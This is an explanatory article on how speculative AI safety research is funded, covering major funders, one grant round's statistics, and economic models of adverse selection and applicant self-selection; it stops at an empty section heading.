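# Adverse selection and applicant self-selection in funding speculative AI safety research

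## How speculative AI safety research is funded

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act on aims that nobody gave them. Some of it resembles ordinary engineering, such as testing a model before its release. Other work is speculative, meaning that any one project will probably produce no benefit but has a small chance of producing a very large one. Private donors, a few public bodies and some AI companies pay for most of the speculative work. Funders that take applications can choose only from the people who apply, so what they fund depends on who applies as well as on how carefully they read the proposals.

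Speculative AI safety research covers a wide range of projects. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems, including what designers should make a system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They hope this would let developers predict what kind of model training will produce. Both projects appear in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announces a British government programme. An even stranger project studies "acausal" interactions, or how AI systems might deal with agents they can never contact by reasoning about what those agents would do. Three people with grantmaking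 budgets gave it $80,000, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

Even funders who want speculative safety research are cautious about it. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a roughly $40 million call for technical safety research, covered 21 research areas. One was new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning getting systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. The foundation marked this area with a dagger, which meant that it set a high bar for proposals on the topic and discouraged undecided applicants from choosing it. The staff also admitted that their list favored subjects their evaluators knew.

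Markets fund little speculative AI safety research because it rarely produces anything to sell. Once a researcher publishes a theorem about when a trained model will deceive its overseers, every developer can use it for free, and the people it protects from accidents pay nothing either. The exceptions tend to be services, such as Apollo Research's tests for signs that models are scheming against their developers. Apollo raised a seed round of about $20 million in 2026, according to an estimate in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

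Science agencies face a different difficulty, because they usually fund universities on the advice of specialists in an established discipline, and speculative safety work often starts with one person and no institution. The Long-Term Future Fund once published fictionalised versions of proposals near its funding bar, including $6,000 for weekends spent replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs, $60,000 for six months of independent work on deceptive models, and $175,000 for three years of a doctorate. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small. Science agencies can still support this work, and UK Research and Innovation, the main British science funder, now backs the government programme mentioned above.

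### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, partly to prepare the field for new donors. Only some of this money funds research. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, states that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025.

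Coefficient's staff usually find projects through their own research (Manifund, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, 2026), although the foundation also runs calls for proposals on set topics. A typical grant now needs active approval from the grantmaker investigating it and one other person. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

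The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 from 2017 onward, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. Anyone could apply at any time without an introduction. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. They explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers had since built large programmes in the same areas and that the managers had other valuable uses for their time. The unusual grants that most excited them, including those to individuals and for-profit companies, also caused the fund's host the most legal trouble. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also takes applications from anyone and will typically make grants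 below $150,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through a method it calls the S-Process. Applicants use one form to apply for the main round and request a small, fast "Speculation Grant". Around 40 trusted individuals have budgets for these grants, and approval guarantees a place in the main round. In that round, a panel of evaluators specifies a curve for each application, showing how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. The donor uses similar curves to specify how far to defer to each evaluator, and software calculates the grant amounts from both sets of curves. SFF staff report that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds held a Speculation Grant. This figure leaves out the requests that failed at the Speculation Grant stage, so it does not show how often requests succeed.

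Under this method, a project needs only a few strong supporters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and pessimistic organisation in the field. A panel of three contributed $1,561,000 of this and the main panel of six contributed $46,000, though part of the gap may be because one panel left the project to the other. SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Manifund lists $63.13 million across 115 grants for the main round of 2026, after Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor.

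Manifund is a platform on which larger donors give budgets to "regrantors", individuals who then make grants on their own judgement. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund counts 331 grants totalling $5.1 million over the programme's life, an average of about $15,000 each. Regrantors can ask for proposals, and the platform publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons. Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged into Resolution. Manifund values that early funding at $7.6 million, more than its whole regranting budget to date. But the calculation measures success by Coefficient's later grant, so it shows that the regrantors anticipated what a bigger funder would support, which is weaker evidence than a research result would be.

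Governments and companies fund some of this research jointly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of foundations, companies and public agencies. The project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed. A larger sum may come from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026, but it has no application process for safety work.

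Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion across 13 funders, of which about $142 million, or 8%, comes from funders that take general applications. These figures are rough because many are best guesses, some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and the 8% excludes Coefficient's calls on set topics. Even so, funders initiate most of this funding, and open applications matter most to people whom no grantmaker yet knows.

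### One round from call to award

The Alignment Project used the open route, and AISI published the number of applications at each stage. The institute launched the programme in July 2025 with a little over £15 million and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI on their budgets, plans and "theory of change", the steps by which the research would do some good. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in depth, and 60 projects received funding.

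| Stage | Entered | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 800+ | 101 | at most 12.6% |
| Full proposal | 101 | 60 | 59.4% |
| Whole round | 800+ | 60 | at most 7.5% |

About 700 of the roughly 740 refusals came at the first assessment, before applicants had written a full proposal. More than half of the applicants who passed it were funded. The counts don't show how many of those 700 deserved a longer look, or how much of the shortlist's later success came from AISI's coaching. The winners also came from fewer countries than the applicants did. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) places the 60 projects in 8 countries.

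The funding had grown to £27 million by the February 2026 awards. The announcement describes that sum as available, while the programme's website describes it as awarded. If all of it went to the 60 grants, they averaged £450,000. In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both promised a second round for the summer. A later notice on AISI's programme site says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to run other academic grants. Anyone who had planned to revise and resubmit a failed proposal therefore had to look elsewhere, and some of those proposals have presumably reached other funders.

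### Adverse selection

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) is the classic account of how hidden quality affects a market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner of a used car knows how good it is, but the buyer does not. In Akerlof's example, a car's quality *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, its owner values it at *q*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*q*. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold.

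At any price *p* of 2 or less, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less are willing to sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them and the average falls again. At a price above 2, every owner is willing to sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so no car sells at any price. This is an example of adverse selection, in which the people most eager to trade are worse than average in ways the other side cannot see.

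Grantmakers borrow the phrase, and they tend to run three separate matters together under it.

Researchers decide whether a funding proposal is worth the effort based on what they privately know about their own ability and prospects. This self-selection can improve the applicant pool or make it worse. The funder benefits if weak researchers don't apply because they expect to be rejected.

Adverse selection can also arise because a funder's applicants may be those whom other funders have turned down. Open Philanthropy's call closed to ordinary applications in April 2025, and AISI's Alignment Project opened in July. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had rejected could then apply to AISI, while one who was fully funded had less reason to. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and Manifund regrantor, considered this kind of adverse selection when he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for writers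 on AI. He wrote on Manifund that the project had slipped between the existing funders, and so "there's not adverse selection in funding this". By his account, other funders had missed the project, so its lack of funding was not evidence of poor quality.

Reviewers' choices are a separate problem from who applies. Reviewers' scores contain evaluation noise, the part that does not reflect a project's merit, so a panel can choose poorly even from an excellent pool. When a set of grants disappoints, a funder will find it hard to tell whether the applicant pool or the review was at fault. The two problems need different remedies, because better reviewers will not bring in people who never applied and a wider call for applications will not make a panel's scores less noisy.

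Grants also differ from car sales because they have no price that can adjust for doubt. A buyer who suspects a lemon offers less, and a lender who doubts a borrower charges more interest, but the recipient of an ordinary grant repays nothing and the donor takes no share of the result. Offering a smaller sum is a poor substitute, because the chance of a breakthrough does not scale with the salary, and half a salary may not be enough to hire anyone. The donor can therefore only refuse or attach conditions, such as payment in stages.

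A grant programme can suffer from adverse selection, but Akerlof's argument does not prove that it must. In his used-car market, good sellers leave because buyers who suspect poor quality offer less. A funder that pays every successful applicant a full budget gives strong researchers no such reason to leave. If they stay away, the likelier causes are the work of applying, the low odds of success and better offers elsewhere. Researchers also know less about their projects than owners know about their cars, because nobody can say in advance whether a speculative project will work. If an applicant hides something from a funder, it is more likely to be limited ability, low commitment or a string of earlier rejections.

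A funder that loses confidence in the quality of its applicants can also stop reading their proposals. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, leaves most proposals unanswered, and Astralis, a foundation with similar ambitions based in Britain and Sweden, accepts no unsolicited requests, according to Manifund. It is unclear whether concern about applicant quality motivates either policy. Each foundation has fewer than 20 staff and may lack the time to review more proposals.

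## Who chooses to apply

A researcher thinking of asking for a grant has to set the work of applying against an uncertain reward. Let *θ* be the merit of the project, *p*(*θ*) the chance that a project of that merit wins, *b* the grant's worth to the researcher beyond the outside option (what they would do and earn without it), and *c* the application cost. The researcher applies if

*p*(*θ*) · *b* > *c*

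or, dividing both sides by *b*, if the chance of winning exceeds *c*/*b*. Someone who would spend $3,000 worth of effort applying for a grant worth $50,000 to them should go ahead whenever they rate their chances above 6%.

The main burden of applying is time. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed astronomers and psychologists who had applied to American federal agencies. Lead researchers reported an average of 116 hours of preparation, nearly three working weeks. Some of that time would have gone into the research anyway. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) cites another survey in which scientists said that about 38% of their proposal-writing time contributed directly to their scholarship. Rejection can also be embarrassing. If the embarrassment is as bad for the researcher as losing an amount *d*, the chance of winning has to exceed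 (*c* + *d*)/(*b* + *d*) to make applying worthwhile. If *d* is $2,000, the required chance in the example rises from 6% to 9.6%.

As long as reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones at all, *p* rises with merit, so the inequality selects for stronger applicants, which benefits the funder. If two researchers each need at least a 6% chance of funding to make applying worthwhile, the one with a 20% chance applies and the one with a 3% chance does not. Economists call a hurdle that works this way an ordeal. It sorts people only if applying takes effort, so software that makes proposals easy to draft weakens it.

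### How noisy review enlarges the pool

In *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, Adda and Ottaviani (2023) model a whole grant programme based on this decision. Each researcher knows their own merit, and all face the same application cost *c* and would gain the same benefit *b* from a grant. A panel gives each proposal a score that reflects its merit plus some evaluation noise, and funds those that score above a threshold set so that the awards use up the budget. Researchers apply if their chance of funding is at least *c*/*b*, so the weakest applicant's chance is exactly *c*/*b*.

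With a fixed budget, noisier judgement by the panel leads to more applications and a lower average merit among applicants. Noise makes the chance of winning depend less on merit. If the panel moved its threshold to keep the weakest applicant's chance at *c*/*b*, every better applicant would win less often than before, and some of the budget would go unspent. To spend it, the panel has to lower the threshold further, which raises everyone's chances and draws in people who had not thought it worth applying.

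Suppose a field has 100 strong researchers and 400 middling ones, who compete for 40 grants and apply only if their chance of winning is at least 6%. If the panel can always tell the two groups apart but cannot rank people within them, the middling researchers have no chance and don't apply, and each strong researcher has a 40% chance. If the panel cannot tell the groups apart at all, it picks at random. All 500 researchers then apply, because each still has an 8% chance, and strong researchers win only 8 of the 40 grants on average. This second panel's poor judgement does harm by changing who applies, since it would have given all 40 grants to strong researchers if the middling ones had stayed away.

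Applicants to speculative programmes are unlikely to know their own merit as well as the model assumes. Adda and Ottaviani address this with a version in which each researcher gets only a noisy impression of their merit. Merit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a researcher whose impression is *t* should expect a true merit of *t*/(1 + *τ*²), where *τ* measures how noisy the impression is. With *τ* = 1, that is half as far from average as the impression, so someone who thinks their project is two standard deviations above average should expect it to be one above. This brings researchers' estimates of their chances closer together, so self-selection sorts them less well. In this version, more noise in the panel's evaluations still increases applications, but more noise in applicants' impressions reduces them.

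### Perfect review and the empty pool

Some funders fix the success rate and set the budget accordingly. Most institutes of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, fund every proposal above a set percentile of its panel's scores. The European Research Council (ERC) divides its budget among its panels in proportion to the applications each receives, so all panels have the same success rate.

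If a funder awards grants to a fixed share of applicants, perfect review would leave nobody applying. Suppose that 100 researchers intend to apply and the panel will fund the best 20% of applications. If the panel judges merit without error and the researchers know their rank, 80 of them can foresee failure and won't apply. With 20 applicants left, the panel would fund only 4, so another 16 drop out. Since 20% of 4 is less than one grant, the last 4 have no reason to apply either. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation. Unlike the collapse of Akerlof's used-car market, which happens because buyers know less than sellers, this one happens when the panel knows as much as the applicants.

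The collapse depends on the budget shrinking as people leave. A fund with perfect review and a fixed budget of 20 grants would receive applications from only the best 20 researchers and fund them all, which is the most efficient result possible. The pool also doesn't empty if the fund has an absolute quality bar and enough money for everyone who clears it, because one applicant's withdrawal doesn't reduce the others' chances. The Long-Term Future Fund worked roughly this way. The paradox therefore matters for agencies that equalise success rates across panels, but has little bearing on most AI safety funders.

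Even at those agencies, review is noisy enough to keep people applying, which usually prevents the collapse. But in the model, if merit follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few projects are worth far more than the rest, a fixed success rate can empty the applicant pool however noisy review is. The NIH guards against this, perhaps by accident, by ranking each proposal against those its panel scored in the current round and the previous two, so proposals in a strong round can win more than the usual share of awards.

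Noisy review can raise or lower the number of applications to a fund with an absolute bar. If the noise is symmetric, it raises the number whenever *c*/*b* is below one half. Suppose the bar is 70 points, the noise is bell-shaped, and *c*/*b* is 6%, so researchers apply if they have at least a 6% chance of success. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers whose true merit is about 54 or more will apply. When the standard deviation doubles to 20 points, that threshold falls to about 39. The effect reverses when *c*/*b* is above one half, because then only people who expect to clear the bar apply, and noise lowers their chances. Few grants can have a ratio that high, so a fund with a bar should also expect noisy review to attract more applications.

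### A test at the European Research Council

Adda and Ottaviani used a change in the ERC's budget rules to test the link between noise and applications. The ERC sorts proposals into 25 panels in three domains. It used to reserve about 39% of its budget for the life sciences, 44% for the physical sciences and engineering, and 17% for the social sciences and humanities, and then divide each domain's money among its panels in proportion to their applications. A 2014 reform abolished the reserved shares, and from 2015 all 25 panels drew on one budget in proportion to applications. The history panel, for example, had competed for money only with other panels in the social sciences and humanities, but now competed with molecular biology as well. If noise attracts applications, the noisier panels should have gained from the reform.

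The ERC's own reviewer grades were not available, so Adda and Ottaviani measured noise with 40,156 grades from the Research Council of Norway. The grades covered 9,964 proposals from 2002 to 2021, about four for each proposal. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of successful ERC proposals and used it to assign each Norwegian proposal to the ERC panel it most resembled. In validation tests, the model chose the right panel 74% to 83% of the time. They then calculated how often reviewers of the same proposal gave it the same grade, with several corrections for chance agreement. Reviewers agreed most in mathematics and astronomy and least in history and cultural studies.

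After the reform, funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60% and funding for the life sciences fell by 20%. According to the main estimates, a panel with one standard deviation more noise received 0.4 standard deviations more applications, measured by the money requested, and its share of the budget rose by about the same amount. For a typical panel with 4% of the ERC's budget, that increase in share would have been about half a percentage point. Using other measures of agreement, the effect on applications was up to 0.6 standard deviations.

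The evidence is thin for a study of 25 panels, because it in effect compares three domains before and after the reform. The statistical method removes everything permanent about a panel, including its own noise, which Adda and Ottaviani assume to be constant. The remaining variation is the change in the average noise of competing panels, which was the same for every panel in a domain. Anything else that increased applications in the social sciences after 2014 would look like an effect of noise, although Adda and Ottaviani found no sign that the panels were already diverging before the reform. The test also counts applications without measuring the merit of the applicants, so the claim that the extra applicants are weaker still rests on the model.

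### A field without a shared paradigm

Adda and Ottaviani argue that noise tends to be highest in fields that lack a shared paradigm, meaning broad agreement on which questions matter and what would count as an answer. Much speculative AI safety research lacks one. An expert on optimisers and an expert on acausal interactions may have no common standard for comparing two proposals, and reviewers often disagree even in settled sciences. An open call for such work should therefore attract many applications that are unlikely to succeed. The Alignment Project's 800 applications for 60 grants are consistent with this, but a generous new programme might have drawn many applicants in any field.

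Noise in review also affects which call a researcher chooses when they have time for only one. Suppose a very able researcher has a 70% chance of winning a grant in a call for conventional machine learning, where reviewers agree, and a 40% chance in a call for speculative safety work, where they don't. A weaker researcher's chances are 5% and 15%. If the grants are equally valuable, the able researcher applies to the conventional call and the weaker one to the speculative call. Adda and Ottaviani find this pattern when they let candidates choose between fields. For given acceptance standards, candidates who are talented in both fields choose the one with more accurate review, and less talented candidates prefer to "hide in the noisier field".

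A funder might respond by putting speculative and conventional proposals before one panel. In the model this favours the conventional ones, because a sensible panel discounts a noisy score. Suppose merit in both fields averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and one proposal from each field scores 80. If the noise in the conventional field has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate of the conventional proposal's merit is 74. If the noise in the speculative field has a standard deviation of 20, the best estimate of the speculative proposal's merit is only 56. The panel will fund the conventional proposal, and speculative researchers who expect this have less reason to apply. Adda and Ottaviani see the same effect at the NIH, where clinical research succeeds less often than the basic research reviewed by the same panels. They think reviewers agree more about basic research.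 A separate call protects speculative researchers from this comparison, but it also attracts more long shots.

All of this assumes that reviewers' errors are unbiased, so that a better project always has a better chance. Reviewers of speculative work may instead be biased, for example against ideas that sound strange. If the most valuable projects are also among the strangest, *p* could fall as merit rises, and the researchers a funder most wants would be the first to give up applying. The ERC test cannot detect this pattern.

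### When strong researchers have better offers

The value of a grant, *b*, has so far been the same for every potential applicant, but in AI safety it probably varies, because AI companies recruit from the same group of people. A researcher with a company job offer gives up more by taking a grant than one without an offer, so *b* may fall as merit rises. If it falls fast enough, self-selection becomes adverse selection.

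One of the Long-Term Future Fund's fictionalised proposals asked for $60,000 for six months of independent work. A strong candidate might have a company offer of $150,000 for the same period and be willing to give up as much as $95,000 to work independently. The grant is worth $5,000 more to this person than the job ($60,000 + $95,000 − $150,000). A weak candidate who doesn't care about independence, and whose best alternative pays $20,000, would gain $40,000 from the grant. Applying would take each of them $3,000 worth of time.

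| Candidate | Chance of winning (*p*) | Worth beyond outside option (*b*) | Expected gain (*p* · *b*) | Application cost (*c*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.4 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | Stays away |
| Weak | 0.1 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | Applies |

The strong candidate is four times as likely to win, but the grant is worth only an eighth as much to them. Self-selection helps the funder when *p* · *b*, the chance of winning times the grant's value to the applicant, rises with merit, and harms it when *p* · *b* falls with merit. The reviewers' skill determines how fast *p* rises, and the job market largely determines how fast *b* falls.

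The ordeal now keeps out the strong candidate instead of the weak one. A cost above $4,000 would keep both out and a cost below $2,000 would let both in, but no cost would keep out only the weak one. Paying more does not separate them either. An extra $3,000 would bring in the strong candidate, whose expected gain would rise to $3,200, but it would also make the grant more attractive to the weak one. More accurate review can separate them. If the strong candidate's chance of winning a grant rose to 65% and the weak one's fell to 5%, their expected gains would be $3,250 and $2,000, and only the strong candidate would apply. Better reviewers can therefore bring in people who would otherwise stay away, provided that researchers hear about the improvement and believe it.

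The example uses the same $3,000 application cost for both candidates, which understates the funder's problem. For a 116-hour application, $3,000 values their time at about $26 an hour. The strong candidate's time is worth far more, and at $100 an hour the same application would cost $11,600. Most applications to small safety funds are presumably much shorter than one to a federal agency, but an application of any length costs the most for people with the best alternatives.

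It is harder to say how often real researchers face this choice. The result is sensitive to how much candidates value independence, which nobody can observe directly. If the strong candidate would give up $98,000 for independence instead of $95,000, *b* rises to $8,000, the expected gain rises to $3,200, and they apply. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) cites evidence that researchers accept lower salaries for the freedom to choose their own questions. This may be especially true of researchers with an unusual agenda, since a company is unlikely to pay them to pursue it. For them, *b* could even rise with merit.

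Even if a grant pays much less than a company would, salary figures alone can't show how many able people the lower pay keeps from applying. A funder would need to know how many considered applying and took a job instead, and its records don't include them. This loss is probably smallest among students and recent graduates who don't yet have company offers, and largest among researchers with a record that companies already value.

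### Researchers who do not apply

Some evidence on non-applicants comes from a survey of professors at about 150 American institutions, which Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, analysed. The professors reported how they expected to use their time over the next five years. Of the 4,135 who did research and also had other duties, such as teaching, about 36% expected to spend no time raising money. The others expected to spend about seven hours a week on it, or 15% of their working time. Only 3.3% of the professors who received the survey completed it, so these shares may not hold for the whole profession. The sample also covered every field, including the humanities, where many people can work without grants.

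Whether the 36% include many able researchers is a separate question. Myers cites several studies of science agencies in which applicants published much more than non-applicants. This suggests that self-selection favours the funder in ordinary science, as the simple version of the inequality predicts. But publications are a poor guide to merit in speculative research. Reviewers also tend to reward a long publication record, so people who have one probably apply more often whether or not their next idea is good.

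Another reason not to apply this finding to AI safety is that professors who win grants usually keep their posts, and the money pays for students, equipment or time away from teaching. They do not have to give up a salary, so a good outside option does little to reduce *b*. An independent researcher who lives on a grant has to turn down other work to take it. Adverse selection is therefore a greater danger for a fund that pays individuals' living costs than for a programme that pays universities, even if both support the same kind of research.

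Professors may also find applying less of a burden. In Myers's data, professors who planned to spend more time fundraising did not expect to spend less time on research, after he controlled for the funding they would receive. One explanation is that writing a proposal improves the project and makes the researcher more eager to work on it. However, these are forecasts by people who had all decided to seek money. A company researcher who has never needed a grant may see writing a proposal as a waste of three weeks.

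### Moving researchers into a field

A funder can also try to change who applies by naming the subjects it wants studied, as Open Philanthropy did with its 21 research areas. Whether this works depends on how willing researchers are to change direction. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied this willingness using NIH calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each call typically had a budget of $2 million to $3 million. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier work resembled the topic, then inferred from who entered each competition how much money would compensate a scientist for a given change of subject.

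*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in their research, which is more than any common type of NIH grant provides. Changes of that size are nevertheless common in the data. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that a change of one standard deviation required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published version has no such figure and mentions only a substantial amount of funding.

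In the inequality, having to switch fields reduces *b* for everyone outside the field. It also increases *c* if the funder wants preliminary results, because the outsider then has to do some of the new work before applying. Neither effect applies to people already close to the topic, so a targeted call will draw mainly on them. In a small field, they may be the same people who applied to the last call.

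These sums probably do not apply to AI safety. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may have to replace equipment and retrain laboratory staff, whereas a machine learning researcher or mathematician can often start on a new problem with the tools they already have. If switching cost these people as much as it cost NIH scientists, the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, which averaged about $43,000, could not have attracted anyone from outside the field.

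Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. After the awards, the winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the subject of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. A single grant seems to have drawn scientists to a topic only temporarily.

The scientists who pursued targeted calls appear to have been more productive, and Myers concludes that this may more than make up for the expense of getting people to switch. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) used thought experiments to study researchers' preferences among grants. It also concludes that a grant's design probably matters more through the researchers it attracts than through any change in how they work.

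## How abundant money and AI-written proposals change who applies

In the earlier example, a researcher who had to put in $3,000 worth of effort to apply for a grant worth $50,000 to them needed at least a 6% chance of winning. If the grant's worth doubles, the required chance falls to 3%. If instead software cuts the cost of applying to $500, it falls to 1%, and if both happen, it falls to 0.5%. Both may soon happen in AI safety. Shareholders in AI companies have promised enormous sums to charity, and language models can draft a proposal in minutes. More people should apply, but whether the new applicants make the pool worse depends on why they had stayed away.

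### The argument of 2022

The fear that money attracts the wrong people dates mostly from spring 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was spending heavily. The fund gave money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to AI safety and other causes. Many of its grantees belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. The fund collapsed with the exchange that November, amid fraud. It had awarded only about $150 million to $200 million by then, according to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished*.

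The forum user CitizenTen described the problem that April in "The Vultures Are Circling". Word had spread that very young people were getting large grants, and strangers online were telling each other that they only had to pretend to care about a cause. CitizenTen had heard of chat groups devoted to gaming the admission process. The Atlas Fellowship was offering a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions, which CitizenTen thought was enough to make people willing to cheat. But CitizenTen opposed stricter standards because they would eliminate the risky grants that justified the spending.

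Opportunists can keep their jobs while collecting a grant, an advantage that the essay does not mention. Suppose a grant pays $60,000 for six months of research. A sincere researcher gives up a $50,000 salary to do the work and so gains only $10,000. An opportunist who plans to do almost nothing can keep the job and gain the full $60,000. If applying costs each of them $3,000, the sincere researcher needs a 30% chance of winning to break even and the opportunist needs only 5%, so even a small chance of fooling the reviewers is enough to attract opportunists.

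Ben Kuhn, a software engineer, made a stronger claim that May. If opportunists merely took half the money, he wrote, the loss would be tolerable, because a few outliers produce most of the value and halving the budget would only halve the results. He thought the share would keep growing until opportunists had nearly everything, unless somebody acted to stop them. He based this on how large companies decay:

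1. Managers who care about the company put its interests ahead of their own promotion, so managers who care only about promotion overtake them.
2. The careerists then push out the others, whose behaviour they find hard to predict.
3. Senior people learn most of what they know from their direct reports, who can hide whatever would make them look bad.

Kuhn retold a friend's story about a company where almost all the rank-and-file staff considered one group extremely incompetent, largely because its manager led it badly. Senior people from outside the group blocked the manager's promotion by signing a memo against it, but the manager was promoted in the next round. Kuhn expected that in a field funded by grants, opportunists would prefer each other's company and obscure what their projects had achieved, while sincere people would find the atmosphere unpleasant and leave.

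Under Kuhn's account, strong researchers might leave a field that pays them well because they no longer trust the people around them, whereas good sellers leave Akerlof's used-car market because buyers offer too little. Larger grants could not win these researchers back and might drive more of them away.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, described similar fears in an internal memo, part of which he published. He feared that abundant funding would create "a market for lemons" by attracting people who were more willing to deceive. He thought that within five years many of the movement's leaders might each have somebody working full time on how to get money or status out of them. He saw a precedent in universities, where academics in competitive fields told him that between 25% and 75% of their lunchtime conversation was about impressing committees and getting posts, with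 a median answer of about half.

Someone replying to Habryka questioned whether this was bad. A health charity that wants a recommendation from GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, may spend years working out how to get one. If GiveWell measures the right things, the charity has to become better at saving lives. Trying to please a funder does good when the funder can check results, but mostly produces better salesmanship when it can't, which is closer to the situation in speculative research.

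### Do opportunists take over?

One commenter who replied to Kuhn disputed his mechanism on two grounds. The first was that funding was much harder to get than the rumours suggested, since the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned down many people who shared the movement's aims. The second was that the right words might win a first grant, but anyone who wanted more money would have to show results. By this argument, an opportunist would either produce results, and so stop being a problem, or lose funding before gaining any power.

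Whether opportunists take over a field depends on who stays after each grant renewal. Suppose a field starts with equal numbers of sincere and opportunistic grantees, and nobody new arrives. If 80% of opportunists but only 60% of sincere grantees continue after each round, because opportunists sell themselves better and some sincere people quit, opportunists make up 81% of the field after five rounds. If renewals reward results instead, and 40% of opportunists and 80% of sincere grantees continue after each round, the opportunists' share falls to 11% after three rounds.

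Renewal works poorly as a filter for speculative research, because most sincere projects also end without a visible success. Suppose half of all grantees are opportunists, whose projects never visibly succeed, and each sincere project has a 5% chance of a visible success. Among the grantees without one, 51% are opportunists, so the funder learns almost nothing from the lack of a success. The funder has to judge whether the grantee did serious work along the way, which takes more expertise than counting results. The reply to Kuhn is therefore more convincing for an organisation that runs courses or builds software than for a theorist with a strange idea.

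Another commenter disagreed with how Kuhn had separated opportunists from sincere people, and argued that few people are pure opportunists, but that among any ten sincere people, the one most willing to network may end up with the most influence. Someone had joked to this commenter that a few weeks of mingling in Oxford would change more minds about European policy than the same time spent writing. This kind of selection can happen without fraud, and it would be very hard to detect because the ability to persuade people is also useful in a good research leader.

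The evidence on both sides was mostly anecdote. CitizenTen admitted relying on hearsay and conversations, and said sincere people still far outnumbered the rest. Kuhn cited second-hand remarks about easy money, one grantee who privately conceded that their project barely fitted the donor's goals, and one organisation that the movement had expelled. He thought the grantee's project would do a lot of good anyway, and that more funding was probably still worthwhile overall. When somebody asked which AI safety organisations had lost funding for lack of results, people named two and mentioned others that were not public. Nobody compared the applicants of 2022 with those of earlier years.

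FTX's collapse ended the experiment before anyone could learn whether Kuhn was right. It also showed that abundant funding does damage when it ends. Some people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety projects, and after the collapse more applicants were competing for roughly the same budget as before FTX. One person who remembers the episode guesses that perhaps hundreds of people made career decisions they would otherwise have avoided. Their mistake was to trust that the funding would last, which has little to do with the quality of their research.

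### The money promised by late 2026

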